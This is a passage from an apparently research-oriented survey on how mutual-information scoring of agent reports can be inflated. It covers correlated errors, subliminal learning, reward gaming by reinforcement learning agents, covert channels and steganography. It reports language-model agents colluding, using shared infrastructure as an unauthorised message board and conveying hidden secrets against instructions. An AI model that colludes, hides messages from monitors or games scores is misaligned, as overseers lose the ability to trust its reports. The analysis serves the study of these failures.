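The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from setting both to 0.5. A probe that tracks the truth satisfies both terms, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe tracking any other yes/no property of the questions does so equally well. If *h* is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero.

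The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Probes that had identified whether a review was positive fell to chance accuracy (50%). Two simpler unsupervised methods sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search. The added word acted as shared noise between the two versions of each question. The result was similar when the prompt included the opinion of a fictional "Alice", a feature more likely to occur in real text.

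*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a later method that groups similar activity patterns and normalises each group separately, which reduces the influence of a prominent feature such as the added word. The most prominent remaining feature may still be something other than knowledge.

The second case depends on the models having a common origin. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except three-digit numbers and separators, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student sometimes became more likely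 to name cats as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the shared starting weights. When a student starts with the teacher's original weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move the student in the same direction the teacher moved. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Later work suggests that the effect is more fragile and less dependent on a shared start than it first appeared. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the details of training and on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In one series, a student model chose wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the original instructions, about 13% without them, and 9% before training.

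In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. For some models, much of the preference still transferred through how often each number appeared after Tang and colleagues scrambled the sequences.

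None of these experiments used a correlation-based score. They are relevant because related models can share a trait that leaves traces in text in which a reader would see only numbers. Removing suspicious words from reports would not remove these traces. The traces could also matter when models train on each other's answers, as copies of Llama-3.1-8B did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, although Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

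### How shared training differs from collusion

Colluding agents change their reports to raise the score, whereas correlated errors come from training and would exist even if nobody calculated a score. An evaluator who finds that two models agree more than their accuracy explains can therefore conclude that they have something in common, but not that either is dishonest. Near-perfect agreement also doesn't mean that the reports are right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

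Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing agents that make different errors helps with correlated errors. Hiding the partners' identities, shuffling the items and preventing communication can all hinder collusion, but they don't change correlated errors. Swapping partners can at least reveal that models have a common origin. Giving the same model a new prompt adds little, according to *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping. In that study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent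 to about 2.6 independent votes.

Mixing strong and weak models helps more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel may be less accurate.

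Qiu and colleagues also recommend diversity. They proved that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium among models with different prior beliefs if the pool is large and representative. A large pool averages out differences between the models, but enlarging it does not remove a mistake they all share.

If the agents can't be changed, the scorer can correct for their similarity. For two models that are each wrong with probability *e* and whose errors have correlation ρ,

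agreement = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ)

When agreement is 90%, a scorer that assumes ρ = 0 infers an error rate of about 5%, while one that knows ρ = 0.44 infers about 10%. Conditioning on a known common source, as in the last section, can also remove part of the dependence. But estimating ρ requires essays with trusted verdicts, and accurate models make few errors to learn from. On 100 such essays, Anna and Ben would each make about ten mistakes and share about five. That is enough to show that their errors are related, but it gives only a rough estimate of how strongly.

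## How reinforcement learning agents satisfied information objectives without doing the task

Models with correlated errors score well by accident, whereas reinforcement learning trains agents to find ways to score higher. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase the total reward.

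Usually someone writes a reward for each task, such as a point for every metre a simulated robot walks. Writing good rewards is slow and difficult, so researchers have also tried rewards that measure information and don't require a task description. Like a correlation-based score, such a reward is high for any behaviour with the right statistical pattern, useful or not. Most of the agents in these experiments were small neural networks in simulated environments. Unlike the agents in Robertson and Koyejo's marker experiments, they received the score as feedback and could change their behaviour to raise it.

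### Skills that differ by the angle of a joint

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, wanted a simulated robot to learn a repertoire of movements before anyone gave it a task. At the start of each episode, their method, DIAYN, draws a label Z at random, such as a number from 1 to 16, and the robot keeps that label until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, sees the robot's state S, which includes its joint angles, and guesses the label. The robot's reward at each step is

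log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives it after seeing the state. On average this is a lower bound on I(S;Z), the mutual information between labels and states. The label and the state take the place of two agents' reports, and the discriminator takes the place of the critic. Eysenbach and colleagues hoped that the labels would come to stand for skills such as running and jumping, which someone could later reuse for a real task.

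With 16 equally likely labels, the reward can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A robot can earn all 4 bits by running in 16 different directions, or by standing still and bending one knee to 16 slightly different angles, if the discriminator can tell the angles apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues saw this problem themselves. They noted that a discriminator may be able to tell two skills apart by some tiny detail even when the behaviour is essentially the same. Their remedy was to reward randomness as well, so that the full objective is

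I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

where A is the robot's action. The last term pays each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A knee that jitters would stray into angles that belong to other labels, so skills should have to move well apart to stay recognisable. This seemed to work. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. Ant, a four-legged robot, learned to jump and to walk in curves. Some skills even did well on a benchmark's own task, although the robot had never received that task's reward.

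Later experiments were less encouraging. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN on Ant with labels made of two continuous numbers, and the robot learned to take various postures without going anywhere. They also found that on both Ant and HalfCheetah, the robot's state changed less between the start and end of an episode after training with DIAYN, or with a related method called DADS, than when it acted at random.

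In another test, a controller used the learned skills to get HalfCheetah over a row of hurdles. With DIAYN and DADS, the controller did worse using skills trained for 2 million episodes than skills trained for 500,000. The extra training made the robot better at satisfying the information objective but worse at jumping.

One reason is that mutual information doesn't depend on the size of the differences between states. It stays the same if we multiply every state by a thousand or apply any other reversible transformation. The objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and Park and colleagues argue that training settles on whichever is easiest to reach. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the objective as H(S) − H(S|Z), which is high when the robot visits many states overall but few under each label. Holding one fixed posture per label minimizes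 the second term, and 16 different postures give the first term enough variety to reach the 4-bit limit.

The reward also discourages a robot from leaving a posture once the discriminator recognises it. A familiar posture earns 4 bits, while *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that a state no skill has visited earns nothing. The discriminator has no basis for a guess there, so it gives each of the 16 labels a probability of 1/16, and the reward is log₂(1/16) − log₂(1/16) = 0.

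### Making distance count

Park and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), pays for distance. It learns a function φ that turns each state into a point, and rewards each step by

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where s′ is the next state. The robot earns more by moving its point further in the direction given by the label z. The constraint is that φ can't exaggerate: for any two states x and y,

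‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

A small change of posture now earns a small reward. With 16 separate labels, Ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three postures and two flips.

Even this reward had a loophole when each label was a list of zeros with a single 1. The average label wasn't zero, so the robot could collect a reward by going to the same distant place whatever its label was. Park and colleagues fixed this by shifting the labels so that they averaged to zero.

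LSD measures the ordinary distance between two states, which means little if the states are camera images. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore count the minimum number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Their objective is

I_W(S;Z) = W( p(s,z), p(s)p(z) )

Mutual information and the Wasserstein distance, W, both compare the distribution of real pairs with that of shuffled pairs, but W measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Of the 12 methods compared, only METRA learned various ways of moving around for a four-legged robot or a humanoid using only images.

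Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, defend mutual information against this criticism. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They start from a lower bound on the information between a label and a pair of consecutive states:

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[log E exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]

The first term rewards movement that matches the robot's own label, and the second subtracts how well that movement matches randomly drawn labels z′. The paper shows that METRA's φ approximately maximises this bound, so METRA is more similar to the older methods than it appears. The paper's simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns φ directly from the bound and performed about as well as METRA on most tasks.

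However, both METRA and CSF drop the second term when they reward the robot. When Zheng and colleagues restored it, so that the robot maximised the mutual information bound alone, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. Their defence therefore shows that mutual information can be part of a good reward, but their experiment supports Park and colleagues' view that it isn't enough by itself.

The original objective also has theoretical support. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, skills that maximise mutual information give the best starting distribution of states for learning a task that an adversary chooses. The same paper shows that these skills generally don't include the best policy for every task.

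In some methods, the designer instead specifies which differences matter. Researchers had often given DIAYN's discriminator only the robot's position, which makes the robot travel but rules out other kinds of skill. DUSDi, a 2024 method described in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), rewards information between a label and chosen target variables, and penalises information between the label and all other variables. Like a teacher who conditions on essay length, the designer has to know beforehand which variables are relevant.

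### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another information reward pays an agent for being surprised. The agent learns to predict what will happen next, and its reward is the size of its error, for example

−log p(s′|s,a)

where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the state that followed action *a*. Designers hoped that an agent would go where its predictions were bad, learn to predict what happens there, and move on when nothing surprised it any more.

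Rewarding an agent for surprise fails to encourage exploration if something in the environment is truly random. For example, a television might have eight pixels, each of which turns black or white at random when the agent presses a button. Each new picture has a probability of 1/256, so it gives log₂ 256 = 8 bits of surprise, however much the agent learns. A corridor stops being surprising after a few visits, so an agent that keeps pressing the button earns more reward than one that explores.

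Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent that stops moving and switches channels forever.

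The problem also appears with newer agents. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that learns to reach a given goal with one that also earns a novelty bonus called RND (random network distillation). The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as the other agent. It also covered 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other, because every new picture counted as a new state. Someone who judged exploration by coverage would have preferred the distracted agent. The television reduced task success modestly, by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the other.

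In principle, the agent should be paid for what it learns. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works. The *information gain* from an observation is

I(s′;θ|s,a) = H(s′|s,a) − H(s′|s,a,θ)

The first term is the surprise the agent expects, and the second is the surprise that would remain for someone who already knew how everything worked. Once the agent knows that the television is random, both terms are 8 bits, so the gain is zero. By contrast, if a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the agent gains 1 bit the first time it tries the door, and nothing after that if the door never changes.

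A real agent doesn't know θ, so it has to estimate how much of its surprise is unavoidable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests such an agent in simulated rooms. A noisy television greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited, but it hardly affected the agent that estimated its unavoidable surprise.

A different approach, dating from the early 1990s, rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) finds that the simplest version is unreliable in an environment with both predictable and random cells. This version rewards the drop in prediction error after a single training update, but on a random cell the error can drop by luck. On average, the agent ended with a higher error than one that explored at random. The paper's method learns how much error to expect and rewards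 the difference between the actual and expected error. It reached a given level of accuracy more than 21,000 steps sooner than the one-step version, which needed 34,400.

Several recent methods differ mainly in this baseline. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a paper on curious robots, describes a method that compares the agent's current model with a slowly updated copy. The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards improvement, but the paper still calls reliable exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. *CIG* (2026), short for conditional information gain, tested exploration with televisions whose picture the agent could refresh at will but not predict.

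If Anna and Ben both watch the television, its picture is shared noise, and appending it to their reports would raise their mutual information score by 8 bits. It would not raise a score based on information gain about θ, because that score measures information about something the designer cares about. Measuring information about an essay's quality could give the same protection, but this requires trusted evaluations.

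### Agents that receive a common random number

Several agents sometimes have to act at the same moment, like wolves that surround their prey. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that agents coordinate more easily if each can predict what the others will do. They therefore added the mutual information between the agents' actions to the ordinary task reward *r*. For two agents, the reward at each step is in effect

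r + α I(A₁;A₂|S)

where α sets the value of each unit of information. (An earlier method rewards agents for influencing each other, but it either makes one act first or measures the effect on a later action.)

The added term turned out to be zero. If each agent looks at the state and then chooses by itself, the probability of a pair of actions is a product:

p(a₁,a₂|s) = π₁(a₁|s) π₂(a₂|s)

The ratio inside the logarithm of mutual information is then 1, so the information is 0 in every state, and training can do nothing to raise it. Private coins don't help, for the reason they don't help Anna. To get round this, Kim and colleagues gave all the agents the same random number Z at each step, which changes the formula to

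p(a₁,a₂|s) = Σ p(z) π₁(a₁|s,z) π₂(a₂|s,z)

This sum generally can't be written as a product. If Z is a coin and both agents go left on heads and right on tails, their actions share 1 bit.

To calculate the reward, they train a network *q* to predict one agent's action from the other's. The mutual information is H(A₂|S) − H(A₂|A₁,S). Predictions from *q* can't be better on average than the true probabilities, so

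I(A₁;A₂|S) ≥ H(A₂|S) + E[log q(a₂|a₁,s)]

An agent raises the right-hand side by varying its actions in ways that its partner's action predicts.

In this case, the designers supplied the shared noise on purpose, as a common random number. No other source of information was available, because the formula conditions on everything the agents can see.

In *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kim and colleagues compared the method with four others on simulated tasks that included chasing prey, collecting treasure and walking together. It earned the most reward, with large gains on tasks that required close coordination, such as a hunt in which four agents needed to split into pairs. It also beat five other methods on a version of StarCraft II with infrequent rewards. Removing the random number lowered performance on the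 walking task.

But the trained agents didn't need the noise. Kim and colleagues replaced Z with its average value, a constant, and measured the total reward in the hunting task again:

| Number of agents | With the common random number | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
| 4 | 1,123 | 1,147 |

With a constant in place of the random number, the agents' actions are independent given the state, so the mutual information between those actions, given the state, is zero. Their performance was almost unchanged. The noise had helped during training by making them try actions together, and what they learned stayed in their networks. In a small example from Kim and colleagues, two agents have to meet. Training with a random number taught one to move right and the other to move left, and they still met when the number was held constant.

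The task reward kept these agents useful. If the only reward were for information, wolves that can run in four directions could reach the maximum of log₂ 4 = 2 bits by using Z to choose a direction for the whole pack at every step, without looking at the prey. With a task reward, this strategy is better only if the reward for information is large enough. If the pack loses 1 point per step by ignoring the prey, it still gains overall once the reward exceeds half a point per bit. No task reward discourages such strategies when a correlation-based score is the only reward, or when researchers train language models only on majority-vote rewards, as some do.

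Kim and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same random number generator and starting value before deployment. Each agent can then produce the same numbers without exchanging messages, as long as their clocks agree.

### Messages that matched actions and changed nothing

Agents' messages can correlate with their behaviour even when the agents are not communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found such a case in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent picks an action and the payoffs depend on both choices. Before acting, the agents could send each other one of several symbols without penalty. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them.

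The agents' messages came to predict their own next actions, as if each agent were announcing its plan. The correlation was just as strong when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that the original messages could not affect anyone. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action, for games with two, four and eight actions per player.

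| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| random messages delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows explain the correlation. Each agent normally used one network to choose both actions and messages, with separate outputs only at the end. To choose good actions, the network had to group the games internally by the action each one called for. The message output used the same layer, so it tended to give different symbols for different actions even when its own weights were random. The correlation nearly vanished when actions and messages had separate networks.

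The messages were of little use to the receivers. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, and these were almost as accurate without the agent's message, because the payoffs already gave most of the same information.

Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. Correlating one agent's messages with the other's actions across many games can fail to detect listening. Suppose Anna always announces her move truthfully and Ben always chooses the best reply. If the best reply to "left" is "left" in half of the games and "right" in the other half, her message and his action are uncorrelated overall, even though he relies on every message.

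Their measure, the *causal influence of communication*, avoids both mistakes by changing the message. It takes one game, keeps everything else fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn and records how likely the receiver is to choose each action. It then calculates the mutual information between message and action within that game, using

p(a,m) = π_receiver(a|o,m) π_sender(m)

where *o* is what the receiver sees apart from the message. The result is averaged over many games. A correlation with the sender's own plans adds nothing, because the substituted messages no longer depend on those plans.

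In 89% of the two-action games, the measure was within 2% of its minimum, the value it takes when messages have no effect. The figure was 98% with four actions and 99.9% with eight. (The reported minimum is 1.386 for the two-action games, where mutual information should give 0. This equals the natural logarithm of 4, the number of available messages, and the minimums for the larger games follow the same pattern, so the calculation seems to have added a constant.)

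Lowe and colleagues suspect that this kind of false signal can arise whenever messages and actions come from shared layers, which is a common design, though they don't claim that it happens often. They also warn against testing for communication by switching the channel off, since a network may perform badly on an unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

However, substituting messages does not detect shared noise. Suppose two wolves choose their direction from the same coin flip. If an experimenter forces one wolf to go right when the coin lands on left, the other still goes left. By this test neither wolf influences the other, yet their actions share 1 bit of information. The experimenter would have to change the coin's outcome to find the connection.

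## Hidden channels between agents

The wolves coordinate through a coin flip they both know, without sending each other anything. Other agents do pass information to each other, sometimes by a route that nobody intended for messages or in text that looks ordinary. The terms "convention", "covert channel" and "steganography" are easy to confuse here.

### Conventions

A *convention* is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. For example, driving on the left would work as well as driving on the right, but each driver wants to use the same side as everyone else. The philosopher David Lewis gave this account in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Conventions don't require explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) repeats David Hume's example of two men in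 a rowing boat, who fall into the same stroke without discussing it.

Language models can form conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model in a group and paired them at random. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gained points if its partner chose the same letter and lost points otherwise. It could see its last five rounds, but nobody told it it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15, and groups of 200 also reached a consensus.

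This convention is not hidden, and it would earn nothing under a correlation-based score because a letter that never changes has no entropy. To raise such a score, agents need a convention that links reports to items, such as "long essays pass".

### Covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and doesn't want it to leak the data to the program's owner. Even if the program's messages were blocked, it could leak data by making the computer busier at some moments than at others, which a second program on the same machine could observe. Lampson used the term *covert channel* for routes like this, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". The program's bill could also contain leaked data, but Lampson counted it as a legitimate channel because the owner is supposed to receive it. Files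 and other storage made up a third category.

By this classification, a code inside Anna's review resembles a message in the bill. A review is meant to convey information, so the channel is legitimate even if its content is not. If Ben learned something from the minute at which Anna submitted her review, the timing would be a covert channel. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident at OpenAI in which agents working on separate tasks used shared infrastructure as an unauthorised message board. This fits the storage category.

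Lampson suggested that a customer who can't afford to close a covert channel could limit its capacity instead, and noted that a standard form for bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A leak of that size may be acceptable to someone protecting a large file, but it is too much for a correlation-based score, since careful readers in the running example share only 0.32 bits per essay.

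### Steganography

*Steganography* conceals the existence of a message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, illustrates it with a puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Openly encrypted letters would give them away, so their letters have to look innocent. (The terms overlapped early on. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, also called such a hidden route a covert channel.)

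Cachin treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C(m) be the probability that an innocent prisoner sends the letter *m*, and P_S(m) the probability that a prisoner with a hidden message sends it. The divergence between the two distributions is

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(m) log₂( P_C(m) / P_S(m) )

A hiding method is ε-secure if this difference is at most ε. If it is zero, the two kinds of letter have the same distribution and the warden can only guess. A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1. But small differences add up, so a warden who sees many letters has a better chance of detecting hidden messages.

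The result depends on what the warden considers innocent. A secret message can be perfectly hidden among strings of random bits, but as Cachin points out, no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the definition is impractical for language models' reasoning because nobody has a sample known to be innocent. It instead proposes comparing how useful a text is to readers with and without the code.

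Cachin's definition also helps explain what agents can gain by hiding. Suppose Anna and Ben use the same coin flip to decide their verdicts on each essay. Anna's verdicts look normal on their own because half of them are "yes", as when she is honest, but the two sets of verdicts look suspicious together because Anna and Ben never disagree. Honest readers would agree on 20 essays in a row only about 2% of the time.

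Like the students who go by length, Anna and Ben can remove this evidence by each reversing a random 10% of the verdicts. But they then earn only the honest score. To score higher, they have to leave a statistical difference that a scorer who knew the honest distribution could find with enough data.

### Length, dialects and open codes

Suppose two graders both pass long essays and fail short ones. They are following a convention if each does so because the other probably will, but not if each simply believes that long essays are better. Either way, they submit the same reports and earn 1 bit per essay. They can do this without communicating or reading each other's verdicts, because each can see how long the essay is. A search for secret communication between them would therefore find none.

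Agents that learn to communicate by playing games often develop a private dialect. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes agents that named pictures with strings of numbers. The first number in the name for a pizza meant food, and the first two together meant baked food. In another experiment, a pair of agents used different codes for the same meanings depending on which agent was describing which object. An outsider has to study a dialect like this to read it but can easily see that it exists, so it is a convention but not steganography.

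The last case is a code that every reader can decode. Suppose Anna and Ben publish the rule behind their 8-bit title tags. An outsider then learns as much from the tag as Ben does, but the tag still adds 8 bits to their score. Agents therefore don't need secrecy to inflate a score, although they may need it to avoid being caught.

### A photograph hidden in a map

A hidden channel can also arise unplanned if a training objective requires information to survive a step that would normally lose it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports an example in CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs.

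Training imposed two requirements. The output had to look real to a further network that tried to spot generated images. A round trip also had to return the original image, so training minimised

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

for photographs *x* and maps *y*. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A network that saw only an ordinary map could not know which of these photographs it came from.

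CycleGAN's reconstructions were nonetheless almost identical to the originals. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint texture in areas that had looked blank.

They then added noise to the maps to locate the information. Fine-grained noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had much less effect, so most of the information was in the faint texture rather than the visible map.

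Together, the two requirements reward hiding information, even though neither explicitly includes it. A scorer that rewards shared information and rejects odd-looking reports creates a similar incentive. However, agents writing reports may find it harder to learn to hide information than CycleGAN did. CycleGAN's training calculated how a small change to each pixel of the map would affect the reconstruction, and adjusted both networks accordingly. An agent that receives only a score for each report has much less to learn from.

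Chu and colleagues suggest adding a layer to the maps where the network can store the missing details openly, which would make it less likely to hide them.

### Agents that communicated about noise

CycleGAN preserved information about a real photograph. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found agents that communicated successfully about inputs with no content.

In their game, a sender and a receiver saw the same two pictures, each showing a different one of 463 kinds of object. The sender knew which picture was the target and sent one of 100 symbols. The receiver saw the pictures in random order and chose one, and both agents earned a point if the choice was right. In a second version, the receiver saw different pictures of the same two kinds of object, which was meant to encourage symbols for general ideas such as "beaver".

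The agents received each picture as a list of 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network. After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these lists with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Version used in training | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
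| different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

If errors are equally likely in both directions, a success rate of 95% means that the receiver's choice and the sender's target share 0.71 bits of information, more than twice as much as Anna and Ben share about real essays.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the agents represented the pictures internally. For each network, they calculated the similarity between its representations of every pair of pictures, then correlated these similarities between networks. After successful training on the same pictures, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the original image data. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original data but −0.27 for the sender, while pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

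In the four of 100 training runs that failed, the agents agreed much less with each other (0.39) but stayed closer to the original data (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). The agents that learned to communicate had therefore moved further from the content of the pictures. Lazaridou and Baroni suggest that these agents were comparing shallow visual properties. For example, agents could solve the task with as few as two symbols by comparing the average brightness of parts of the two images.

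The agents' symbols were in plain view, so they were a private dialect rather than steganography. But the experimenters could not tell from the agents' success what the symbols were about, and a scorer who sees only high mutual information cannot tell either.

### An agent that signalled by moving

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting each other's actions. An agent *k* received the usual reward for its task plus a bonus for its influence on another agent *j*:

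Σ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) log( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) / p(a_j | s_j) )

Here s_j is what agent *j* sees, and the sum runs over its possible actions a_j. The numerator is the probability of an action given what agent *k* actually did, and the denominator averages that probability over everything agent *k* might have done. Suppose agent *k* moves half of the time and stands still the other half, and agent *j* goes north 90% of the time when agent *k* moves and 10% of the time when it stands still. The bonus is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. On average, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given what agent *j* sees.

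In one of the games, agents collected apples and cleaned a river, and each could see only its own surroundings. In one of the high-scoring runs that Jaques and colleagues examined, most agents wandered while waiting for apples to appear, but the agent with the influence bonus moved only when it was pursuing an apple. When it moved, a neighbour could therefore infer that there was an apple out of sight, and when it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that there were none. Movement was not meant for communication, so this was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, though a helpful one.

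This was a case study of selected runs, although Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in a second game. The signals were probably useful because the other agents earned only task rewards, with no influence bonus, so they had no reason to react to movements that carried no information about apples.

Another experiment gave the agents a separate channel for messages. In the river game, training worked best when the sender's messages earned only the influence bonus, but every agent chose its actions for the task reward alone. The agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more in the task, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other game.

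A correlation-based score provides no such safeguard if it is the only reward, because Ben gains by responding to Anna's signal whether or not the signal is related to the essay.

### Hidden communication between language models

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews et al., 2025) showed that a badly specified training reward can also lead language models to develop hidden communication that nobody intended. The researchers designed their methods to bring out this behaviour reliably, so the result does not show that it is common. Standard countermeasures, including rewording the messages, did not fully prevent it.

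Dineen and colleagues found that some newer models can do this without any weight updates, using only feedback on whether the pair of agents had succeeded. Although their instructions prohibited it, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents conveyed a secret with 98.8% accuracy after 60 rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. A receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds got only 26% right from the same messages. Of the five models tested as senders, two succeeded in all ten games, one succeeded in three games, and two succeeded in none.

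Separate copies of a model also shared some expectations before they interacted. When Dineen and colleagues asked new senders and receivers to match weather descriptions to four values, both favoured the same order. Related models may therefore need less feedback than unrelated ones to reach a convention.

In these games, the receiver had to recover a particular secret to succeed. Agents scored on correlation have an easier task, because they can match on any variable.

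### Signals inside the report

Agents could raise a score by putting a hidden signal in the reports that the critic reads, or by exchanging the signal beforehand and using it to decide what to write.

As with the secretly encoded tags described earlier, a signal in the report raises the score only if the critic can read it. Anwar and colleagues build on a measure of *usable information*, which depends on the reader's abilities. The usable information in a text Z about a variable Y is

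I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

where V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. H_V is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best of these methods gives to the true value. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. For a limited reader it can be much less. For example, encrypting a text may preserve all of its Shannon information about a topic while making the topic much harder to predict for a reader without the key.

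A language-model critic can miss a signal that two agents share. Suppose Anna and Ben both have the same 8-bit number. Anna writes it in digits, and Ben writes it as an invented word, with a different word for each of the 256 values. A critic without Ben's code can't match his words to Anna's numbers, so the score doesn't rise.

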